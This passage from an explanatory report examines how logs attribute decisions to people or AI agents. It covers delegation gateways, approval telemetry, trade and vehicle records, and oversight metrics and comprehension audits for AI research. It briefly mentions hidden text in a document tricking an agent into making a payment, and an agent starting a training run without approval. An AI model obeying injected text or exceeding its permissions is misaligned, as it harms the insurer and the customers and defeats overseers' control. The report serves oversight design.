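
- the agent's actions;
- the causal links between them, where a connected chain of links is called a trace;
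- details of each action, such as the account that took it, the tool, the time and the result.

They assume that none of this depends on which delegation an action belonged to.

Suppose the agent is paying claims under the standing permission when a handler who has read one of the files tells it to pay that claim too. The first three columns below show the log, and the last two show two different histories that would produce it.

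| Time | Action | Trace | Authority in history 1 | Authority in history 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Read claim A | 1 | Standing permission | Handler's instruction |
| 10:02 | Read claim B | 2 | Handler's instruction | Standing permission |
| 10:03 | Pay $280 on claim A | 1 | Standing permission | Handler's instruction |
| 10:04 | Pay $240 on claim B | 2 | Handler's instruction | Standing permission |

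In the first history the agent decided to pay claim A, and in the second the handler did. The traces correctly link each payment to the file that the agent read first, but they don't show who chose to pay. If an auditor later asks why the insurer paid claim A, the insurer can't tell from the log whom to question.

The general proof has the same structure. Take any log with at least two actions, and suppose that there were two delegations. Assign some of the actions to the first delegation and the rest to the second, then divide them up differently. In symbols, the log is the output of a function that throws away one of its inputs:

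F(actions, links, details, authority) = (actions, links, details)

Both assignments therefore produce the same log, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. Even the four actions above can be divided between two delegations in 14 ways.

The proof relies almost entirely on its assumption, so its practical importance depends on how often real logs fit that assumption. The two histories would have left different records if the handler had given the instruction from a separate account and the log had recorded that account, or if the log had kept the text of the handler's message. Even when the records are identical, the proof rules out only certainty, and an analyst may still have good reason to think one history much more likely than the other.

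The paper's six-action example doesn't illustrate the result, though the proof doesn't rely on it. Dividing the actions by trace produces the same two groups as dividing them by tool.

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to see how badly guesses can go wrong. They tried to recover all the actions under each delegation by grouping actions with the same trace. This method recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's actions when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when agents often retried failed steps. It recovered all of them when agents started other agents, because the simulation happened to give each of those delegations a single trace. The researchers chose settings that would stress the methods, so these figures don't show how often real investigations fail.

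### Attaching the authority to each action

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the delegation when the agent acts. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, a piece of software that sits between the agent and its tools. The gateway does four things:

1. It gives each delegation an identifier and ties it to the authenticated person or service that granted it.
2. It attaches that identifier to every tool call made under the delegation, including calls by other agents that the first one starts.
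3. It translates each tool's own commands into a few common verbs, such as read, write and share.
4. If it can't find a delegation for a call, it marks the call "unbound" or "unknown".

The fourth step is easy to overlook, but without it an empty field could mean either that nobody authorised the payment or that the software failed to record who did.

The gateway has to supply the identifier because an agent that wrote its own might attribute a payment to the wrong permission, either by mistake or because someone had manipulated it. Mishra and Sharad therefore treat anything the agent adds as an unverified hint.

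In a small test with real tool calls, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each record and delayed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. The claims desk's agent makes 40,000 calls a month, so the fields would add about 10 megabytes to its log each month.

The new record would also make some shifts visible. Mishra and Sharad propose listing the kinds of action an agent has taken under each delegation and raising a flag when a new kind appears without a new grant of authority. If the desk authorised an agent in March to summarise files, and in June the agent writes its first fraud marker under the same delegation, somebody should find out why. The check would miss a change within one kind of action, for example if an agent that had always written recommendations began to recommend rejection more often.

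A gateway records only the calls that pass through it. In the simulation, each call had an 80% chance of doing so, which means a job of 20 calls would have a complete record only about 1% of the time. Real gaps are more likely to affect whole tools than random calls. This makes them easier to find, because a tool that the desk uses every day stands out if it never appears in the log.

The identifier shows which grant of authority covered an action, so it records formal authority but not real authority, meaning who actually decided. If hidden text in a customer's document tricks the agent into paying, the payment still carries the delegation's identifier. To find out who decided, the desk needs a record of the decision itself.

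### What OpenTelemetry and Claude Code record

OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for telemetry, has conventions for generative AI. The database company Greptime (2026) points out that older tracing standards had categories for web requests and database queries but none for starting an agent. The new conventions add one. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* includes fields for the model, the agent's name and version, the conversation, several kinds of token count, and each tool call's inputs and results.

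That list has no field for the person who approved an action or for the permission that allowed it. The page now links to a separate repository where the list is maintained, so new fields may appear there first. TinyFish's essay *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* attributes the gap to the intended audience. The conventions serve developers who are looking for faults and need to know which version of the agent ran, rather than auditors who need to know who allowed it to run.

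The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires every record of an agent's run to name the operation and the provider, but most other fields depend on what is available. Software leaves out the conversation text unless someone chooses to include it. This protects customers' privacy, but it also removes the handler's message that would have shown who decided to pay claim A.

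Decisions not to act are missing as well. *Proposal*, a request posted by slovingu8688-beep on the project's GitHub page, asks for a standard event to show that a system considered an action and deliberately did not take it. In a January 2026 copy of the page, nobody had yet triaged the request. The gap matters for claims work, because refusing a customer can mean simply not making a payment.

Claude Code records more about approvals. If a company switches on its telemetry, the software logs an event whenever someone or something accepts or rejects a tool call. Each event has one of six sources, according to Anthropic's current documentation:

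| Source | What it means |
|---|---|
| config | The software settled the matter without asking, or the request for permission failed |
| hook | A custom program attached to Claude Code settled it |
| user_permanent | The user approved and chose not to be asked again |
| user_temporary | The user approved once or for the rest of the session |
| user_abort | The user dismissed the prompt without answering |
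| user_reject | The user refused |

Anthropic's agent for office work, Cowork, logs the same event with the same six sources.

The event's label is useful because it separates a person's click from a setting, and a refusal from a dismissed prompt. But the label "hook" can refer to a fixed rule, another AI model or a program that asks a manager for approval. The event also doesn't show what the user knew or which alternatives they had.

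By default, the event records the type of tool the user approved but not the command. If the insurer connected its own payment tool through the Model Context Protocol, the event would list it as "mcp_tool" and omit its real name and the payment amount. An administrator has to turn on a separate setting to record these details.

Claude Code also gives each user message an identifier and attaches it to the actions that follow until the next message. This is the closest thing in this log to a delegation identifier. It can link a payment to the message that led to it, but not to a standing permission granted weeks earlier.

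When people call on Claude in a workplace chat channel through a feature called Claude Tag, the log doesn't reliably identify who made the request. Claude works under an identity that the whole organisation shares, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields for this purpose. Unless the organisation adds something to the log, two colleagues' requests could look the same, much as in Mishra and Sharad's proof.

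OpenAI's coding agent Codex logs a similar event. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, argues that an organisation can use it to prove that no shell command ran without either a matching approval rule or a person's click. Vaughan also recommends keeping a random 10% of telemetry for routine monitoring, which is reasonable for measuring speed or cost. An organisation that does this should exempt approval events from sampling, because it needs a complete record of them to prove that no command ran without approval.

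### Finding choice points in a workflow log

Organisations also have years of workflow logs from before anyone thought of recording decisions. Decision mining is a technique for finding the choices in such logs. Rozinat and van der Aalst described it in 2006, using an insurance claims process as their example. It has four steps:

1. Software reconstructs a map of the process from the order of events in many cases.
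2. It finds every point on the map where cases went different ways.
3. For each of these points, it gathers what the log contained about each case before the split, such as the amount and the type of policy.
4. It trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict which way a case went.

At the claims desk, the software might show that claims go to payment, rejection or a handler after the agent reads the receipt, and that an unreadable receipt predicts rejection. That rule may never have been written down. A decision tree fitted to Cigna's records would probably have reproduced the list of accepted procedures.

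Decision mining finds where a choice occurred, but not who made it. If the AI's recommendation predicts 98% of outcomes, who decided is as unclear as it is with a high approval rate. The technique also can't find options that nobody has taken. If the desk has never asked a customer for a clearer photograph, the map won't show that option. Decision mining is most useful for listing the choices for which the desk should start keeping decision records.

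### A decision record for one claim

Suppose a customer claims $250 for spoiled food and sends a blurred photograph of the receipt. The agent recommends rejecting the claim, a handler approves the recommendation, and the customer later wins an appeal. A full record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Pay $250, or reject for lack of a receipt; the agent supplied both | Claims application |
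| Proposer | Claims agent, version 4.2, which proposed rejection | Gateway |
| Decider | Handler 17, who approved the proposal | Handler's login |
| Authority | Desk rule 8: handlers decide all rejections; set by the claims manager on March 2 | Register of permissions |
| Evidence shown | AI summary on screen; photograph and policy available but not opened | Claims application |
| Time | Reached the handler on September 4 at 10:31:05; approved at 10:31:16 | Claims application |
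| Reversibility | The insurer can still pay, but only if the customer appeals or somebody reopens the file | Fixed value for each type of decision |
| Outcome | Customer appealed on September 12; insurer paid $250 on September 20 | Appeals and payment systems, added later |

The decider field alone would classify this as a human decision. The other fields cast doubt on that, because the agent wrote both options and the handler approved one in 11 seconds without opening the photograph the case depended on. The record doesn't prove that the handler failed to think. The summary may have described the photograph accurately, and the handler may have seen hundreds like it. Seeding some summaries with errors would test whether handlers notice when a summary is wrong.

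The options field should list everything the handler's screen allowed and name whoever supplied each option. Here the record would reveal a fault in the software, which had no button for requesting a clearer photograph. The manager could then add one, which would help customers more than telling handlers to concentrate.

The decider field should have values for a person, an agent, a fixed rule, no objection before a deadline, and "unknown". If the only options were "human" and "AI", the software would probably enter the name of whoever was logged in.

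To show the authority behind a decision, the record should refer to an entry in a register of permissions, which lists who granted each permission, when, and with what limits. A change to a permission or a rule needs its own decision record, so that a later reader can trace individual rejections back to that change.

The evidence field should identify the exact version of the summary the handler saw, because an AI may write a different one the next time somebody opens the file. A reference to a stored copy is enough and keeps customers' documents out of the log. Recording which files handlers open also amounts to monitoring staff, so the desk should tell them and limit who can see individual records.

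The system has to add the outcome to the record without changing the original decision. If it replaced "rejected" with "paid" after the appeal, the log would falsely show that the correct decision was made on September 4.

When the agent settles a claim under its standing permission, it produces the same kind of record, with the agent as decider and no evidence shown to anyone. The desk would need about 2,000 of these records a month, one per claim, compared with 40,000 records of tool calls. It could then report, for example, that the agent decided 1,000 claims, handlers decided 600 after opening at least one document, and handlers approved 400 without opening any, which would be the first group to investigate.

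No existing system keeps quite this record, but for years some industries have had to log whether a person or a machine was in charge.

### Trade reports that name a person or an algorithm

Investment firms in the European Union report their trades in shares, bonds and many other instruments to regulators. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/590, which has applied since January 2018, sets out the contents of each report. As adopted, it has 65 fields, two of which concern decisions within the firm. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for choosing to buy or sell, and field 59 identifies the one responsible for execution, such as the choice of exchange. These fields correspond closely to the planning and execution decisions that Anthropic's classifier separates in coding sessions.

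A firm enters a national identification number for a person and a code that the firm assigns for an algorithm. The code must be unique to that algorithm or trading strategy, and the firm can't reuse it later, so a regulator can find every trade an algorithm was responsible for, even years afterwards. Field 57 applies only if the firm decided for itself or had a client's mandate to decide, so it stays empty when a client chose the trade.

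These fields are weak evidence because each holds only one name. If a person and an algorithm both took part in execution, the firm names whichever was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. Two firms could work the same way, with traders accepting nearly everything an algorithm suggests, yet one could name the trader and the other the algorithm. A change in one firm's criteria could also look like a shift from people to machines.

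Regulators' systems can reject a report with a missing or badly formed code, but they will accept a valid code for the wrong party. Trading venues must keep the same two fields for each order, which gives regulators a second copy to compare. But the venue gets its information from the firm, so a match shows only that the firm reported the same codes to the venue and the regulator.

The best-known fines concern more basic failures. In 2019 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for errors in about 220 million reports, all made before the two fields came into use. In January 2025 it fined Infinox Capital £99,200 under the British version of the current rules for failing to report 46,053 trades. Neither case was about whether a firm had named a trader for a decision that an algorithm made. The trading rules show that an industry can name a decision-maker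 for each of a huge number of decisions, but they are weak evidence that the names are right.

The claims desk could copy the separate fields for the two kinds of decision and the permanent codes for algorithms. It should avoid recording only a single name, so the model record lists the proposer and the decider separately.

### Cars that record who was driving

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that can drive themselves in their lane on motorways. The driver may stop watching the road but has to take over when the car signals them to. Each car must carry a data storage system for automated driving, separate from the recorder that stores speed and braking in a crash.

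The system doesn't contain a label such as "partly automated". It records events at which control changed or might have changed:

- the driver switches the automated system on;
- the automated system switches off, with the reason, such as a button, the steering wheel or the brake;
- the car asks the driver to take over, with the reason, such as a planned exit, a fault or a driver who isn't responding;
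- the car begins an emergency manoeuvre or brings itself to a safe stop;
- the car detects a collision.

Each entry has a date and time, and an investigator must be able to tell which software version was in use. An investigator can use these entries to work out who was in control at any moment. Sensors and switches supply most of the information, so the record doesn't depend on what the driver or the manufacturer chooses to report. One of the reasons for a takeover request shows that the driver was unable to take control, and approval logs seldom include this kind of information.

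The regulation requires timestamps accurate only to within one second. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation now allows for these systems, a car travels 36 metres in that time. The entries must show the order of events, so an investigator can tell that the driver braked before the collision but not exactly how long before. The log also doesn't identify the driver.

Few cars with such systems are on the road, so there is little public evidence about how reliable their records are. Investigations of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system to which the regulation doesn't apply, show a problem that could affect any such log. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had given up control less than one second before the impact. A record of who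 was in control at impact would then have listed the human driver, who had too little time to do much. NHTSA's crash-reporting order avoids this problem by including any crash in which the system was in use at any time during the previous 30 seconds.

The claims desk could make the same mistake more slowly. Suppose an agent works on a difficult claim for 29 days and passes it to a handler on the afternoon before a 30-day deadline. The handler approves the agent's draft, and the log names the handler. The time field in the model record therefore starts when the case reached the person, and it should also include any deadline.

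NHTSA found another weakness when it closed its investigation in 2024. Tesla mostly received data about crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off, and airbags go off in only about 18% of crashes reported to the police. A car may therefore hold a good record that never reaches the people who calculate the crash rate. An insurer that examined decision records only after an appeal would have the same problem.

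### Platforms that label their own moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain each decision to remove or restrict a user's content. They send these explanations, called statements of reasons, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study of the database, earlier transparency reports gave totals for periods of six months or more, so outsiders could learn little about individual decisions.

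The European Commission's *API and Schema* has two compulsory fields on automation. One records whether the platform detected the content automatically (yes or no). The other records whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated. The specification lists these three values but explains them on a separate page. It has no field for who reviewed the content, how long the review took or whether an appeal succeeded. The Commission revised the format in July 2025 but did not change the two automation fields.

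Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days. The platforms described their use of automation very differently:

| Platform | Most common description of its decisions | Share of its statements |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Automatic detection, fully automated decision | 92% |
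| Facebook | Automatic detection, partially automated decision | 99% |
| Instagram | Automatic detection, partially automated decision | 93% |
| Pinterest | No automatic detection, partially automated decision | 98% |
| YouTube | Automatic detection, decision not automated | 51% |
| LinkedIn | Automatic detection, decision not automated | 64% |
| Snapchat | No automation | 74% |
| X | No automation | 100% |

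Some of this variation may be real, since the platforms handle different material. But Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the same companies' transparency reports and found that the two conflict in several places.

Facebook and Instagram didn't label any decision in the database as fully automated. In their transparency reports for April to September 2023, however, they reported that automated systems removed 46.7 million pieces of content from Facebook and 75.1 million from Instagram, which was 94% and 98% of all the content they removed. The two sources overlap by only a few days, but that can't plausibly explain the gap between more than 90% and zero. Trujillo and colleagues note that the figures agree only if one ignores the difference between full and partial automation. Meta supplied the figures for both platforms, so it seems to have distinguished full from partial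 automation differently in the database and in the reports.

X reported no automation at all, although its transparency report described some, as *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) also points out. Other entries from X are also hard to believe. According to the database, X acted on every item on the day a user created it, and 99.8% of the content was "synthetic media", a category meant for content such as AI-generated images. Perhaps X's software filled in some fields with the same value every time. An analyst who looked only at the automation field would have had no reason to suspect this, which is a good reason to check the less interesting fields in a decision log too.

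The database is well designed in several ways. Its automation fields are compulsory, its records cover individual decisions, and anyone can download them. Public access allowed outside researchers to find the contradictions within months. But a platform could satisfy the format by choosing any of the three values, and readers could not check that choice from the record.

Errors of this kind also affect the totals. In early September 2026, the European Commission's overview of the database showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over six months, with 43% of decisions fully automated. One large platform could change that share sharply by relabelling its decisions or submitting more of them. In the database's first 100 days, Google Shopping submitted 68% of all statements.

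The European Commission monitors the quality of the data and runs consistency checks, according to its *General FAQ*. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties, including the design of X's blue checkmarks and researchers' access to data. As in trading, an official penalty for naming the wrong decider would test the labels much more strongly than a check on their format.

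"Partially automated" would be an especially poor label for the claims desk, because it would cover both a handler who studies every file with the help of an AI summary and one who approves 50 rejections in a minute. The desk can avoid this by calculating its labels from the decision records. A rejection would count as fully automated if no person acted before the letter went out, and as approved without inspection if a person acted but opened none of the evidence. The desk should publish the rule with the totals, so that an auditor can apply it to a sample of the records and check the totals.

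## What AI companies can measure in their own research

Tracing one decision at the claims desk takes records from three companies, but a company that develops AI has nearly all the comparable records for its own research. Anthropic's researchers use Claude to build later versions of Claude, and *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Anthropic runs the model, supplies the agent, employs the people who approve its work and sees how that work turns out. This makes measurement easier, but it also means Anthropic judges whether people still supervise the research properly while gaining from faster research.

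An AI company's most consequential decisions include whether to start a large training run, how to divide computing power among teams and whether to release a model. A company probably makes only dozens of these a year, so control charts and seeded tests, which need hundreds of similar cases, are little help.

### Three metrics that bear on decisions

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for tracking how much AI research AI itself performs and whether people can still oversee it. By oversight they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their main concern is a difference:

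oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

Automation can widen the gap by producing more code and experiments to check, and by leaving researchers with less of the detailed knowledge needed to check them. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave fuller logs than people do and may free researchers to spend more time on review.

Most of the 14 metrics concern other things, such as benchmark scores, headcount or the share of research spending that goes on computing. Three of them bear directly on decisions. The table gives Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be to share:

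| Metric | What the company records | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff's answers about AI's part in each decision | Low to moderate | High |
| 8. Researchers' time | Share of time spent on each activity | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 14. AI permissions | What AI may do, and what human review each action requires | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

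For metric 7, staff would say which of these things happened in a particular decision:

- AI produced the initial options, and people chose among them;
- AI supplied analysis that informed the decision;
- AI drafted the memo or other documents;
- people adopted AI's recommendation without changing it much;
- AI pointed out a risk that changed the decision.

They would also rate how crucial AI was and describe how people oversaw it. Chan and colleagues suggest adding the questions to existing approval steps, such as the sign-off for a training run. The answers would show when a person chose from options that AI had written, which a single name in a "decided by" field would not.

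For metric 8, software would sort the activity on each researcher's screen into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing an agent and reviewing its output. Chan and colleagues would take a shift from doing research to working with AI as strong evidence of automation. To be useful as a measure of oversight, review time needs to be compared with the amount of work under review. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If their review time had risen from four hours a week to six over the same period (invented figures), the time per line would still have fallen by 81%. The software would also not record how hard researchers were concentrating, or any thinking they did away from the screen.

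Metric 14 lists the actions AI systems are allowed to take, such as changing production code, starting a training run, releasing a model or opening sensitive data, and the human review each action requires. A company that uses agents must already have made these decisions, so it mainly needs to write them down. The list covers only formal authority. Chan and colleagues point out that managers may grant exceptions easily and that a required approval may be perfunctory.

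Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. A rise in AI's role in high-stakes decisions would concern them much more if defects in AI-generated work (their metric 9) were rising too. They also warn that many of the metrics register automation only after it has happened, and that a company afraid of government intervention could understate its automation. They suggest that companies report the most sensitive figures to governments confidentially.

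### Why the most direct metric is a survey

An AI company can record far more about its own researchers' use of AI than an insurer could about its claims handlers'. Yet the metric that most directly covers consequential decisions relies on a questionnaire. A log might show that a researcher discussed a training run with Claude for an hour, but the team may then have made the decision in a meeting, for reasons that weren't logged. Software also can't tell which of a researcher's thousands of recorded actions belong to a high-stakes decision until someone defines what counts as one, and Chan and colleagues list that definition among the work still to do.

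Surveys also have weaknesses. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. People may also misjudge how much a recommendation swayed them. And a recommendation that people adopted unchanged is as ambiguous as an approval rate.

A company can still use telemetry to check the answers. If someone signs off that AI only drafted the memo, but the agent's log shows the agent proposed the run and ranked the alternatives, somebody should correct the record. Decision attribution on the team's sessions would provide another account to compare. These decisions are so few that the company could also use a decide-first design for every one, which would be too slow for a claims desk.

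### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

The companies' published figures mostly describe how much work AI does and how often people intervene. In one early example, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 when Anthropic's staff used Claude Code in late 2025. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that such counts don't show why people intervene. A researcher may do so because they understand the code and have found a flaw, or because the program failed and they want the agent to try again.

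*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research and development AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company allocates computing power. Headlines focused on the share of work that Claude "leads", as in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. According to Bodkin and colleagues, that figure is for August 2026, when more than 90% of the work was at the level called "collaborates" or higher.

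The levels come from a scale that Denain, Kwon and Ho published in June at the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5:

| Rating | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
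| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Makes the choices and puts the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

AI "leads" when it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs". Between ratings 3 and 4, the person goes from making the choices to approving the results. The 26% therefore measures delegated decisions more closely than a count of code or tokens would. But rating 4 applies whether a researcher studies every result or approves them by habit. Bodkin and colleagues note that the definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand the work.

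Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective". If one person rated a task 3 and another rated it 4, only the second rating would place the task in the share that AI leads. A total can also hide the most important change. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all the research while progress still depended on people for one activity, such as setting its overall direction. If that activity were one of sixty equally weighted tasks, handing it to AI would raise the automated share by only 1.7 percentage points.

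OpenAI published comparable figures on September 6. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do about three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do.

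eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports two details that are more relevant to who decides. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning also made up only a small part of what the agents did. That second finding has the same weakness as a token count. If an agent spends an hour comparing research directions and a week writing code, planning is a tiny share of its activity, but the hour may have determined what the whole team does next.

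According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. Metric 7 covers these kinds of decisions. OpenAI describes who has the right to make them, whereas the survey would also measure where the options came from and how closely people followed AI's advice. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), includes a section on how researchers allocate their time, the subject of metric 8.

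Outsiders have closely examined one of the two companies, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work with internal data and about 15 staff interviews, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. According to a summary by Globaia, the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone.

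METR's estimate concerns the speed of research, which can increase whether people or AI choose the direction. Readers of the assessment also can't weigh most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that the information could help other AI developers. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions had affected them.

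### Asking staff to explain what they approved

None of these figures shows whether the people who approve AI's work understand it. Some of those people doubt that they do. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code. In July 2026, he placed Anthropic at a stage where people manage agents by exception, and described the company as pushing towards a stage where Claude starts most agents itself.

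In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed to test understanding directly. A comprehension audit works like the oral examination for a doctorate:

1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, meaning a piece of research for which some person or team is accountable. It may include hundreds of agent runs.
2. The auditors study the code, experiments and records, and then call a meeting at short notice.
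3. For up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.
4. The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and the staff can appeal.
5. After a failure, the company pauses development of the contribution and the release of anything that depends on it until the staff have closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release.

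The standard applies to the team as a whole, so at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work. The team must know the design, code and process thoroughly and be familiar with the results. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody can. Auditors look for evidence that the staff understood the work when they approved it, not just by the time of the meeting.

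Such an audit can cover original research, which often lacks the known right answer that a seeded test needs. An auditor can still ask why the team trusts a result. But the audit doesn't establish who made each choice, since a researcher who fully understands a design that AI chose would pass. Asking which alternatives the team considered, and why it rejected them, would come closer to showing who decided.

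If auditors choose contributions at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of audits)

If staff would fail on a quarter of contributions, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the chance is only 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. These figures assume that an audit never passes a team that should fail. One failure in 17 audits would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to about 29%, so a small programme could detect a problem but not track changes in the failure rate over time.

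### Review comments in open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined whether human attention is declining by analysing public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before agents were in common use, with the three quarters up to June 2026. Each quarter had 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code.

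The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for the rest.

Most of this fall may come from the growth in code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would have dropped to 35% of its earlier level. This comparison is rough, because the growth figure is a median for regular contributors and the comment rate covers a wider group. But it suggests that reviewers may be as active as before and have much more code to read. Each line still gets less discussion, which supports the worry about oversight.

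The drop in comments is harder to attribute to AI authorship specifically, because comments also fell by more than half on pull requests without traces of AI. Some of those probably contained AI-written code too, since the traces appeared in only 17% of pull requests and Bodkin and colleagues treat that as a minimum. Reviewers might also rely on automated tools for routine remarks, or have less to object to. A reviewer can also understand a change fully without commenting on it.

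The share of pull requests that another person reviewed changed much less. It stayed at about 80% where there was no sign of AI. It was typically eight percentage points lower where there were signs of AI, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. The exception was 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 accepted pull requests in a quarter, mostly through automation. Their review rate was about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%. Among projects active throughout, it fell only to about 40%, so part of the drop came from changes in which projects were active.

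AI companies' private research may differ from public projects, which have their own review customs and whose contributors have reasons to hide their use of AI. A company could calculate the same rates from its own code in an afternoon, and publishing them would be an easy first step.

### Metrics without a trigger

Bodkin and colleagues' main criticism of the existing metrics is that no value obliges anyone to act. Chan and colleagues don't say how much automation is too much, and according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published figures would trigger limits. For example, Claude's share of work at "leads" could rise from 26% to 60% without the metric itself requiring Anthropic to do anything.

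The criticism is fair, though the companies do have other kinds of thresholds. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy sets one at the point where AI compresses two years of earlier progress into one year, and OpenAI's sets one at the point where a model is as useful to every researcher as a mid-career research engineer would be. Both concern how much AI can do or how fast research moves, so a company could cross either threshold whether people or AI made the main choices.

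In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss reflects how well a model compresses text before any later training, and lower is better. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's loss curve and noted three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

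A rule of this kind would tie a consequence to pretraining loss, which measures the model but not how the organisation around it makes decisions. Two companies could have the same loss even if researchers choose the next experiment at one and agents choose it at the other.

The consequence of failing a comprehension audit is agreed in advance, but deciding whether a team has failed still takes judgement. A team fails if it shows a "significant lack of understanding of important concepts", and the auditors have to decide what counts as significant and important. Some triggers need much less judgement. If the permission list reserves large training runs for people, the first run that an agent starts without approval is a breach, and the company can decide beforehand how to respond.

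### Costs and objections

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing. The estimate leaves out training the auditors and giving them access. It also leaves out release delays, which the pilot wouldn't impose but which would probably be the largest burden of a binding regime.

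Delay gives companies a reason to weaken the audits, especially if their competitors aren't audited. Auditors may be reluctant to resist because they depend on a small number of potential clients for fees or access. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues think the strongest protection is mandatory audits by auditors the company doesn't choose.

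Staff might also cram for an audit. Short notice makes this harder, but a team could have AI write a briefing on every contribution in advance. If people study the briefing before they approve the work, the audit will have improved oversight, but those who only memorise it afterwards may pass by repeating an explanation that AI wrote. Auditors would have to ask follow-up questions to expose this.

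The audits could also lead people to blame individuals for a pace of work that management set. The proposal forbids disciplinary action and makes an executive responsible for fixing failures, but colleagues whose release has stopped will probably know who couldn't answer.

A more basic objection is that people may not need to understand the work if AI can review it reliably. A claims desk could test a similar argument by reviewing past cases again. In AI research, a flaw may stay hidden until it has affected a trained model, so a good record is weaker evidence that the review is reliable. Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies should keep requiring human understanding until there is a strong case that AI review is safe. They cite a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI's help understood it less well, so people may become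 less able to supervise AI as they use it.

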